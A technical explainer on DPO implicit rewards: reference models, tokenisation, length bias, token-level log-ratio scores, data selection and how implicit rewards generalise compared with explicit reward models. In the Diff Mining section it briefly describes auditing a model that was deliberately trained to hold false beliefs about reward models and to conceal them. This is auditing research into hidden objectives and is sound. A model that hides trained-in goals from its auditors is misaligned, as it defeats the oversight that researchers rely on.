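The correct reference model is the one used in the loss, usually the checkpoint from just before preference training. Developers who publish a DPO model don't always publish that checkpoint.

Some evaluations set π_ref to 1 for every response, so its logarithm is 0 and the score becomes β log π(y|x). In the example, the gap between the two log-probabilities is 3.08, compared with 2.38 for the log-ratios. The extra 0.69 is log 2, because the reference model already favoured the Canberra answer by two to one. The simplified score therefore includes knowledge the model had before preference training. This matters to someone who wants to know what preference training changed, but it may not matter to someone who only wants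 the better answer. Yuan and colleagues did no worse without the reference when they scored mathematics solutions.

Leaving out the reference also penalizes longer responses, an effect that subtracting the reference mostly removes. For instance, 20 extra tokens with a probability of 0.5 each lower the total log probability by about 14, nearly six times the gap in the example.

Another workaround is to use an earlier checkpoint, such as the pretrained model, as the reference. The score then also includes everything that supervised fine-tuning changed. Similarly, if developers ran reinforcement learning after DPO and released only the final model, the score also includes what reinforcement learning changed.

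How much this matters depends on the use. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) used implicit rewards to select preference data for training another model, and tried three scorers. Two each paired a DPO model with its supervised starting point. The third paired Gemma-2-2b-it with the pretrained Gemma-2-2b, so its log-ratios covered all of Gemma's post-training. Reward models trained on the selected data scored 75.9% and 75.0% on the RewardBench benchmark with the first two scorers, and 74.9% with the Gemma scorer.

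Qi and colleagues evaluated the reward models trained on the selected pairs, and their results show that a loosely chosen reference is good enough for selecting training pairs. They also conclude that pairs which are difficult for one model are difficult for all, but they did not measure how far the selections overlapped.

### Giving both models the same text

A policy normally splits text into tokens with the same tokeniser as the model it started from. If the policy and the reference model have different tokenisers, the reference is probably the wrong model.

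Unrelated models may split text into different tokens. If one has a single token for "Canberra" and the other splits it into "Can" and "berra", we can't subtract their log-probabilities token by token, but we can subtract the totals for the whole response, since both are log-probabilities of the same text. These totals are slightly too low, because a model could also produce the text through unusual splits that the calculation leaves out.

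Chat models are also trained with a template, fixed text around each message that marks who is speaking. A pretrained model may never have been trained on that template. If the scorer formats the prompt differently for the two models, or in a way that neither was trained on, part of the log-ratio comes from the formatting.

The sum should include the end marker if the DPO loss counted it. Omitting it changes the gap in the example only slightly, from 2.38 to 2.32. Omitting it matters more when labelers cared about length, because the end marker's probability partly determines how long responses are. The sum should not include the prompt's tokens, but including them by mistake leaves the gap unchanged because it adds the same amount to both responses.

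### Length and scale

Because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, small changes in each token's log-probability add up over a long response. If preference training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.05, the total change is −2 for a 40-token response and −20 for a 400-token response. The longer response gets a much lower reward, even if no labeler objected to its length.

Dividing each total by the number of tokens removes this difference. But DPO fitted the sum, not the average, to people's choices, and the two can rank responses differently. When Qi and colleagues selected training pairs by the average instead of the sum, the resulting reward model's RewardBench score fell from 75.9% to 74.2%.

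DPO models also differ in how sensitive they are to length and formatting, so a sensitivity found in one can't be assumed to carry over to another. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) rewrote the responses in a benchmark's chat questions and measured how much each reward model's confidence in the better response fell. They report the average drop divided by its standard deviation. For SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, this was 0.77 when the responses became longer and 0.91 when they gained Markdown formatting. For Tulu 2 13B, the figures were 0.09 and 0.08, neither statistically significant.

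Without knowing β, an analyst can still rank the responses by reward but can't tell how large the gaps between them are. In the example, setting β to 0.5 would raise the predicted share of labelers choosing Canberra from 56% to 77%. With some labelled pairs, the analyst can estimate the scale by finding the multiplier on the log-ratios that best fits the labels. That multiplier reflects how well the log-ratios predict these labelers' choices, and it may differ from the β used in training. For models trained with other losses, the analyst needs the reward formulas for those losses.

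### Which comparisons are valid

We can use the implicit reward to compare two responses to the same prompt if both are scored with the same policy, reference model, template and β. Raw scores for responses to different prompts aren't comparable, because each score omits β log Z(x), a term that depends on the prompt.

The gap in implicit reward between two responses is comparable across prompts. A gap of 2 on one prompt and 0.2 on another means the model predicts a clearer preference on the first, so you can sort a dataset of pairs by this gap.

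Raw scores from different policies are not comparable, even for the same response, because they have different offsets and usually different reference models and values of β. An analyst can check how often two policies rank a pair of responses in the same order. Comparing the size of their score differences requires a reliable scale for each policy.

### A reading for every possible next word

A forward pass gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Subtracting one model's log-probabilities from another's therefore gives a log-ratio for every possible next token. If a prompt asks for a one-word answer, this scores every answer that fits in one token.

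Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used this method to compare Meta's Llama models with Google's Gemma models. They had studied ten explicit reward models built on the two families, using 27 wordings of a prompt that asked for the best thing in the world. The Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while the Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The researchers wanted to know whether the underlying language models already differed in this way.

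With Gemma as the reference and Llama as the policy, the log-ratio defines a reward even though Llama was not fine-tuned from Gemma. That reward describes how the two models differ and was not fitted to human preferences.

The first two formulas in their paper reverse DPO's convention for β, so that β multiplies the reward in the optimal policy. Under that convention the log-ratio should be divided by β, but the paper multiplies it by β. The mistake doesn't affect the ranking of the tokens.

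A more serious problem is that tokens neither model would ever produce can have the largest log-ratios. These invented numbers illustrate this, where p is the reference model's probability and q is the policy's.

| Next token | p | q | Log-ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| Liberty | 0.001 | 0.02 | 3.00 | 0.03 |
| Love | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
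| A stray piece of code | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 9.21 | Almost 0 |

The code fragment has the highest log-ratio because it became 10,000 times as likely, but its probability is still only one in a hundred million. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens this improbable, and they can crowd out the meaningful ones at both ends of the ranking.

To remove them, Christian and colleagues multiply each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

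½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

They call this score the mixture-weighted log-ratio. It is large only if at least one model is reasonably likely to produce the token and the two models assign it different probabilities. Swapping the models reverses the sign of every score but leaves its size unchanged.

### Testing the weighted score

To test the score on a known difference, the team fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer questions about the best thing in the world with one of ten words associated with authority, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". They trained it on 360 prompt–response pairs and kept nine wordings of the question for testing. They compared the fine-tuned model with the original under eight candidate scores, including the plain log-ratio.

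When the test used the same chat template as the training, four of the eight scores, not including the plain log-ratio, put all ten words in their top ten. These were the mixture-weighted log-ratio, a version weighted by the altered model's probability alone, a version that raised all log-probabilities below −10 to −10, and a score based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Without the matching template, the mixture-weighted score and the one weighted by the altered model's probability did equally well. The appendix reports this tie, although the main text claims the mixture-weighted score beat all the others. The team preferred the mixture because swapping the two models reverses its ranking. The test shows the score can find a strong, deliberate change in one-word answers. Training for 50 passes over the same ten words produces a much clearer signal than most preference training would.

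The weighted score is no longer the reward in the derivation, because the policy equals the reference model's probabilities multiplied by the exponential of the log-ratios, not of the weighted scores. Adding the same constant to every log-ratio would also change the weighted scores by different amounts, so an offset that depends only on the prompt no longer cancels.

The weighting changes the ranking even among sensible answers. In the table, training made "Liberty" 20 times as likely and "Freedom" 8 times as likely, so "Liberty" has the higher log-ratio and, by the derivation, the higher reward. But "Freedom" gets a much higher weighted score because the models produce it more often. The weighted score is a good guide to which differences a user would notice, and the log-ratio measures the reward that would explain those differences.

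### "Freedom" and "Love"

Christian and colleagues applied the weighted score to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared each of seven Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with each of three Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). In all 21 comparisons, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", which was always among the bottom two tokens. The gap tended to grow with model size.

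Moving from Gemma to Llama therefore favours "Freedom" over "Love". Whether Llama itself answers "Freedom" more often than "Love" also depends on how strongly Gemma favoured "Love". The 21 comparisons reuse ten models from two families and a single question, so they are not 21 independent confirmations.

The full ranking shows why formatting and tokenisers need care. In the comparison between Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, two asterisks, which begin bold text in Markdown, scored lowest, and "Love" scored second lowest. Near the top, just below "Freedom", were "That", "Un" and "Cur". Some of these probably begin longer answers, which the two model families may split into tokens differently. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons across tokenisers need care. They restricted the ranking to tokens that both vocabularies contain, but the two models may still use the same token differently.

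Broader tests on 54 prompts found the same split between achievement and relationships in the plain log-probabilities of both the pretrained and instruction-tuned models. Half of the prompts were about the worst thing instead of the best. The explicit reward models also showed the split, although they came from the same families and so may have inherited it. The difference between "Freedom" and "Love" is therefore unlikely to be only a quirk of the weighted score.

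### Reading a model's training from unrelated text

A single prompt shows only the differences that matter for that prompt. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) looks for differences across thousands of contexts, to discover what a model learned in fine-tuning without knowing what to ask it.

Their method takes about 1,000 passages of ordinary web text and runs the first 30 tokens of each through the original and fine-tuned models. At each of the 30,000 positions, it subtracts the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and keeps the 100 tokens with the largest increases. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists. The most frequent tokens form a description of the fine-tuning.

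At each position, logits differ from log-probabilities by the same amount for every token, so log-probabilities give the same 100 tokens. The method therefore in effect ranks the vocabulary by log-ratio at each position. The count then replaces the probability weighting used by Christian and colleagues. A stray token may rank high in one context by chance, but it is unlikely to do so in thousands.

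The count also keeps information that the weighting discards. A model trained on documents about cakes is still unlikely to write "cake" in the middle of an unrelated web page, so a weighted score there would be close to zero. But if the probability of "cake" rises slightly almost everywhere, the count will show it. In one such model, the logit for "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts.

Kocher and colleagues tested the method mainly on models that other researchers had trained to have a known peculiarity:

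- Several versions of Qwen3 1.7B had learned false facts about baking, such as the use of frozen butter. In some, the training data contained up to twice as much ordinary text as baking text. At every mixture, the method found more relevant tokens than an earlier technique based on the models' internal activations. An AI agent that received the tokens also made better guesses about the training.
- One model had acquired a liking for cats from training on number sequences alone. Its list included "cats", "kitten" and "furry", along with unrelated scraps of code.
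- Another had learned to hint at the word "smile" without saying it. The list included "selfies" and "photographers", but much of the rest was dashes and short function words.

The hardest test used a Llama 3.3 70B model whose trainers had taught it 52 false claims about what AI reward models prefer, then trained it to conceal them. The most frequent tokens included "AI", "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "decimal", each of which matches one or more claims. Kocher and colleagues report finding tokens related to at least a third of the 52. Other texts produced tokens that match other claims. Multilingual text produced many colour words, which match a claim about Spanish responses, and school mathematics problems produced "odds".

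This success rate comes from matching the tokens to a list of the planted claims, which a real auditor wouldn't have. "Chocolate" suggests a topic to investigate but doesn't reveal the claim that reward models prefer recipes containing it. "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, doesn't show whether the planted claim is that reward models favor or penalize some feature of the language.

A variant of the method groups tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. On a model trained on false facts about both cakes and Python comments, it produced one group about baking and another about code, though "Cake" also appeared among the code words. A third group was mostly fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. Such artefacts are real effects of training, but an auditor could mistake them for something the trainers intended.

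Averaging the logit differences gave noisy results or none. Mixing ordinary web text into the training data often made pornographic words more likely, possibly because earlier training had suppressed them. The method also requires the two models to share a tokeniser, and it works poorly through services that return only the five most likely tokens.

Most of these models had no preference training, so their log-ratios are rewards only in the sense that the log-ratio between any two models is. The method can show what fine-tuning made more likely, but showing that anyone preferred it requires other evidence.

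### Choosing training pairs

Qi and colleagues use implicit reward gaps to reduce the amount of data needed for preference training. They score every pair in a dataset using an existing DPO model and its reference model. They then keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and train a different model on those pairs.

To test the selections, they trained a reward model from Gemma 2 2B and measured its accuracy on RewardBench. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with DPO and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

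| Dataset | Reward model: selected 10% | Random 10% | All pairs | DPO model: selected 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The selected pairs gave better results than a random sample of the same size in every column. Compared with the full dataset, they produced slightly worse reward models on three of the four datasets, and DPO models that were as good or better. On Skywork, even a random tenth of the data produced a better DPO model than the full dataset, so part of the gain there came from training on less data rather than from the selection.

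One large loss is not visible in the averages. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the reward model trained on selected Skywork pairs scored 61.4%, compared with 83.5% for the one trained on all pairs. Qi and colleagues write that their selections beat the full data in over 67.5% of cases, but in their RewardBench table they do so on 11 of 20 scores, or 55%.

The time saved is moderate because every pair needs scoring first. On Skywork, scoring, selection and DPO training took 83 minutes in total, compared with 126 minutes for DPO on all the pairs. The comparison assumes that a suitable DPO model and its reference already exist.

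The paper justifies choosing pairs with small gaps by noting that the weight in DPO's gradient, σ(−m), is larger when the margin m is small. But m is the margin of the model being trained, while the gaps come from the model that scored the pairs. If a new policy starts as a copy of its reference, every pair initially has a weight of 0.5, whatever its gap under the scoring model. The results may still be good because pairs that are hard for one model are also informative for others, but the gradient formula doesn't establish this.

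The method also sorts by the signed gap, so it first selects the pairs where the scoring model most strongly favours the rejected response. Some of these pairs will be labelled correctly and teach the new model something. Others will be mislabelled, like the mislabelled pairs in the run Song and colleagues studied, which had negative margins on average. If the scoring model is biased, the method will likewise select pairs whose labels contradict that bias, whether or not the labels are correct. Qi and colleagues warn that a biased scoring model can pass on its limitations through the selection.

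### Labelling new pairs

The implicit reward can also replace the labeler. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, DICE, in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. A DPO model labels new pairs of responses with its own implicit reward, then trains on those pairs in another round of DPO. The comparisons are valid because each is between responses to the same prompt, and they require no human effort. Christian and colleagues list DICE among several methods that use implicit rewards as training targets.

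They also contain no new human judgements. Suppose the model labels its responses at random, choosing each one as often as its implicit reward predicts that people would. If the second round keeps the original reference and β, the current policy already fits these labels perfectly, so ideal training would change nothing. If the current policy becomes the new reference, the second round applies the same reward gaps again:

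π₂(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(2r̂(x, y)/β)

This is the policy that the first round would have produced with half the β. In the three-response example, with β at 1, the probability of the best response, C, rises from 53% to 80%. The improvement comes from optimising the same reward harder, which helps only as long as the reward is right.

If the model instead always labels the response with the higher implicit reward as chosen, every preference is treated as unanimous. A reward gap of 0.1 and one of 5 then produce the same label, and DPO training pushes both gaps wider without limit. Any bias towards long answers would also enter the new labels and grow stronger with each round.

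Real networks can still gain from self-labelling. The new pairs contain responses that the current model writes, which the original dataset may not cover, and the implicit reward may rank them correctly by generalising from the human labels. Whether the extra round helps therefore depends on how accurately the implicit reward ranks responses that no one has compared.

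## How well the implicit reward ranks new responses

An implicit reward can match its training labels and still rank new responses wrongly. To measure this, researchers take held-out pairs of responses in which a person or a trusted AI judge has picked the better one, and count how often the implicit reward's ranking matches that choice. Random guessing would match it 50% of the time. An explicit reward model is the natural comparison because researchers can train it on the same pairs with the same loss.

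### The first comparisons

RewardBench, released by Nathan Lambert and others in 2024, scores implicit and explicit reward models on the same pairs of chat, safety and reasoning responses. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the studies in which implicit models ranked responses less accurately than explicit ones. But RewardBench doesn't control what the models trained on, so a low score could come from poor training data or from the type of reward.

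Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) removed that difference in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* by training both kinds of model themselves. They used three instruction-tuned models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and three preference datasets. For each combination, they trained an explicit reward model and a DPO model, then tested both on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on pairs from five other datasets. These are the average accuracies over the nine combinations.

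| | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Implicit reward | 76.7% | 63.5% |

The two types did equally well on familiar data, and the implicit reward fell about 3 points behind on unfamiliar data. That gap is small compared with the 10 to 13 points that both types lost when the dataset changed. The gap also varied, and for the smallest model, Gemma 2B, the implicit reward was almost 5 points behind on some datasets but slightly ahead in 4 of the 15 comparisons.

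The team also changed the prompts and the responses in separate tests. To change the prompts, they trained scorers on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they tested scorers trained on UltraFeedback with responses from a different language model. The explicit reward was more accurate in both cases.

On RewardBench, the training data affected which reward scored higher. After training on UltraFeedback, Gemma 2B's explicit reward averaged 69.4% and its implicit reward 63.8%. With Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the averages were 68.5% and 61.6%. But with conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, the implicit reward led 60.1% to 56.3%. Lin and colleagues suspect this is because RewardBench includes chat data, though the implicit reward's largest lead was on reasoning.

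### Matching a response to a request

A more recent benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), shows a wider gap on the narrower question of whether a reward model can recognise what kind of answer a user wants. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses to one task, written by AI models in different styles. Each response comes with a prompt that makes it the most suitable of the four. For example, in an item about armed robbery, someone preparing legal documents needs a short formal definition, while someone planning a workshop for teenagers needs a long, conversational explanation.

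One of their tables gives the share of pairs in which the scorer ranks the suitable response above an unsuitable one. Another gives the share of cases in which it ranks the suitable response above all three others.

| Scorer | Type | Pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
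| Zephyr-7B-Beta | Implicit | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 50.0% | 25.2% |
| Guessing | | 50% | 25% |

The Tulu DPO model is 14.6 points behind the Skywork model on pairs. However, Zhou and Li tested published models, which differ in training data as well as in type. The Skywork model also starts from a different language model than the Tulu DPO model does. The two Tulu scorers share a starting model, and the gap between them is half as large, at 7.3 points. Explicit reward models can also rank poorly, and RM-Mistral-7B did no better than guessing.

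Each response suits exactly one of its item's four prompts. A scorer that ranked the four responses in the same order for every prompt would therefore score 50% and 25%, and the DPO models do only slightly better. Length may be part of the reason, because Zhou and Li add up the log-ratios without dividing by length, and the most verbose responses average 1,117 tokens, compared with 528 for the least verbose.

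### Why the exact tokens matter

Razin and colleagues looked for a cause by holding the data, the loss and the starting model fixed. They argue that an explicit reward generalises through a model's internal representation of a response, while an implicit reward depends more on which tokens the response contains.

An explicit reward model turns the prompt and the whole response into a vector h, the hidden representation, which usually reflects meaning. The reward is the dot product of h with another vector, which training adjusts. Suppose that training changes nothing else. One step on a pair then changes the reward of any other response y in proportion to

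h(y) · [h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)]

So y gains reward if its representation aligns more closely with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's, even if y shares no words with either.

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and so is the change in it. Each token a in y combines with each token b in the chosen response to contribute

ρ · [h(text before a) · h(text before b)]

and the rejected response contributes in the same way with a minus sign. The factor ρ depends on the tokens themselves:

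ρ = (1 if a and b are the same token, otherwise 0) − P(a in b's place) − P(b in a's place) + overlap

The overlap measures how similar the model's next-token probabilities are in the two places. If a and b are the same token, ρ is positive, and the effect is similar to that in an explicit model. If they differ, ρ can be negative, especially when each token would have been likely in the other's place. This is often true of synonyms, so raising the reward of one wording can lower the reward of another with the same meaning.

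For example, suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and one training step favours "Yes" over "No". Let the hidden representation be a single number that measures agreement. The changes below leave out constant factors.

| Response | Starting probability | Change in implicit reward | Hidden representation | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | +0.7 | 1 | +2.0 |
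| Sure | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.9 | +1.8 |
| No | 0.2 | −1.3 | −1 | −2.0 |
| Nope | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.8 |

The explicit reward now ranks "Sure" above "Nope", though neither was in the training pair. The implicit reward falls by the same amount for both. The step raises the raw score of "Yes" and lowers that of "No", and the probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" change only because all the probabilities must still add up to 1.

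Razin and colleagues prove a theorem about cases like this. They assume that training keeps the hidden representations fixed and adjusts only the explicit model's final vector or the implicit model's token vectors. They also assume that every training response is one token long and that both models can rank all the training pairs correctly. The reference model is the starting model, and training uses gradient descent with small enough steps.

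Under these assumptions, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of tokens that never appeared in training stays at exactly 0.5. Each training step changes only the vectors of the two tokens in the pair, so any two unseen tokens keep equal rewards, and the team counts a tie as half right. The explicit reward can do much better because training turns its final vector towards the direction that separates the chosen and rejected training representations by the widest margin. The explicit reward eventually ranks correctly every new pair that this direction ranks correctly.

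The guarantee for the explicit reward therefore depends on the quality of the hidden representations. The result for the implicit reward is an extreme case, because long responses share most of their tokens with the training text. Razin and colleagues also cite Im and Li's proof that, under similar conditions, an implicit reward can generalise well to new prompts if the responses are the same as in training.

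### Paraphrased answers

A small experiment tested the explanation without fixing the hidden representations. The prompts came from the Persona dataset and asked whether a model agreed with a statement. The team wrote four responses that agreed and labelled them as chosen, then wrote four that disagreed and labelled them as rejected. They trained both kinds of reward from each of four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, then tested the rewards on paraphrases of the eight responses.

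Both the explicit and implicit rewards ranked the original responses perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit rewards still had an accuracy of 1.0, while the implicit rewards did far worse than guessing, with 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on new ones. In about 98% of cases, the implicit reward ranked a paraphrased disagreement above a paraphrased agreement.

The theorem predicts ties, so it doesn't explain this reversal. The more general formula allows the reversal, because negative values of ρ can move a paraphrase's reward in the wrong direction. The test also used the same eight responses for every prompt, which made it unusually easy to rely on exact wording. The test shows how badly an implicit reward can fail, but ordinary preference data contain far more varied text.

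### Six models on ordinary data

The team then trained both types from each of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using either general chat data (UltraFeedback) or mathematics data (RewardMATH). They tested the results under token-level shifts, where the wording differs but the content stays similar, and domain shifts, where the subject changes.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
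|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, with responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row gives the strongest support for the explanation. Both types scored almost perfectly on mathematics data from the training source, but the implicit reward did little better than chance on mathematics from another source. However, the two sources may differ in more than wording.

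The chat results are harder to interpret. The implicit reward scores lower than the explicit reward on paraphrased and translated responses, and Razin and colleagues describe it as less robust to changes in wording. But it was already 10.6 points behind on ordinary chat pairs, and the rewording lowered its score by only 4.4 points, compared with 8.7 for the explicit reward. They argue that new responses from the same dataset also express familiar content in different words, so the ordinary test already includes a token-level shift. That may be true, but it makes their explanation harder to test, because a low score on ordinary data would also support it.

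Lin and colleagues found a gap of less than 3 points on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, and no gap for one of their three models. The two studies used different starting models, and their training settings may also have affected the gap.

In the third row, contrary to the usual pattern, the implicit reward scores almost 10 points higher than the explicit reward on mathematics and code after training on chat. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. The earlier study by Lin and colleagues again found a different result. After they trained Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback, its implicit reward scored 71.7% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, which also cover mathematics and code, and its explicit reward scored 83.0%. The advantage under domain shift may therefore depend on the model or the test. In the last row, both types score close to chance, so their similar scores are little help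 in judging which generalises better.

The team also tested whether two other differences between the types of reward explained the gap. An implicit reward uses the hidden representations at every position in a response, whereas an explicit one normally uses only the last. An implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability. The team trained explicit rewards on all the positions and removed the reference from implicit rewards, and found that neither difference explained the gap.

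Explicit rewards can depend on wording as well. When Zang and colleagues replaced key words in chat responses with synonyms, 17 of the 21 explicit reward models in their audit became significantly less confident in the better response. Translation had the same effect on 18 of them. Of the two DPO models, both changes lowered the confidence of SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, but neither significantly affected Tulu 2 13B. This doesn't contradict Razin and colleagues, because the audited models had different training data and the audit measures lost confidence instead of accuracy. A model that could barely rank the original pairs would have little confidence to lose. Still, the results show that sensitivity to wording varies within both types.

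### Is generating harder than judging?

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, an ICML 2025 paper, offers a different explanation for why implicit rewards generalise worse. On its account, DPO has the harder task because it directly trains the probabilities with which a model writes, while an explicit reward model only has to judge answers. Writing a good answer is generally harder than telling a good one from a bad one. The paper also reports that fitting the DPO objective well requires a larger model.

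Razin and colleagues reply that an implicit reward can rank correct answers above incorrect ones even if its policy can't write correct answers. The implicit reward depends on how much more likely a response has become than it was under the reference model, and a response can become thousands of times more likely and still be very unlikely. They prove that a policy's implicit reward can score every correct answer at least δ higher than every incorrect one while the policy's total probability of writing a correct answer is at most exp(δ/β) times the reference model's.

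The best RLHF policy for a reward of δ on correct answers and 0 on all others is one such policy. Its Z is at least 1, so it makes no correct answer more than exp(δ/β) times as likely as under the reference model. With δ at 1 and β at 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model writes a correct answer with probability 10⁻³⁰, the new policy's probability is at most about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Its implicit reward separates correct answers from incorrect ones perfectly, but in practice the policy would never produce a correct answer.

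The team also tested whether training finds such a policy, using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but computer scientists widely believe that finding one is hard in general. The team trained both types of reward model from Pythia-1B on pairs in which the chosen response was a valid cycle and the rejected response listed the same points in an invalid order. On new networks, the implicit reward had an accuracy of 0.993 and the explicit reward 0.980. The policy behind the implicit reward wrote no correct cycles, even for the networks in its training data.

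This refutes the claim that a model has to learn to generate good answers before its implicit reward can identify them. The mathematics experiments of Yuan and colleagues are further evidence against it, because DPO training made a Llama model better at scoring solutions but worse at solving the problems.

But the reply doesn't settle what causes the gap on ordinary text. The theorem shows that a suitable policy exists, but doesn't show that training will find it as easily as it finds an explicit reward. The experiment shows that training can find one, but in an artificial task where the implicit reward did no worse than the explicit one. A version of the rival explanation could still be true, in which token probabilities are harder to learn from a limited dataset, or require a larger model, even if the policy never has to write a good answer.

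The two explanations also overlap. According to the ICML paper, part of the problem is that learning through token probabilities is inefficient when the vocabulary is large and many tokens are rare. The paper proposes removing the log-softmax, the step that turns a model's raw scores into log-probabilities, and reports that this improves the implicit reward. In the "Yes" and "No" example, the change would stop "Sure" from losing reward, but it wouldn't help rank "Sure" above "Nope", because training would leave both of their raw scores unchanged.

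### Ranking well and writing well

Ranking accuracy measures how well a model ranks responses that someone else supplies, not how well it writes its own. The policy in the numerical example above is an extreme case because it ranks perfectly but almost never writes a correct answer.

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues asked how well DPO policies generalise to unfamiliar data compared with policies trained on an explicit reward. Their first results suggested similar performance, but they called for a fuller study. Comparing how well implicit and explicit rewards rank responses doesn't answer that question, because it doesn't test what the policies write. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating responses may help explain why DPO policies often write worse than RLHF policies, as Swamy and colleagues have argued, but they reject it as an explanation for the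 difference in ranking accuracy.

Razin and colleagues cite earlier proofs that policy-gradient training is slow when a reward varies little across a policy's responses, so two rewards could rank responses equally well and still differ in how quickly a policy learns from them. In the six-model study, explicit rewards put more distance between responses than implicit ones, even after the team adjusted for each reward's scale. On ordinary chat data, the average distance was 1.01 standard deviations for explicit rewards and 0.81 for implicit ones.

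Lin and colleagues tested whether a reward that ranks responses better also trains a better policy. They trained Gemma 2B with DPO, had it write eight responses to each new prompt, and used a reward to pick the best and worst as a new training pair. One run used the model's own implicit reward, and the other used an explicit reward model trained on the original data. Both runs started from the same DPO model, which had a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. One round raised this to 11.0% with the implicit reward and 13.6% with the explicit one, and a second round raised it only slightly further, to 11.1% and 13.9%. The implicit reward improved the policy without new human labels, but the explicit reward improved it about four times as much. The test covered only one small model.
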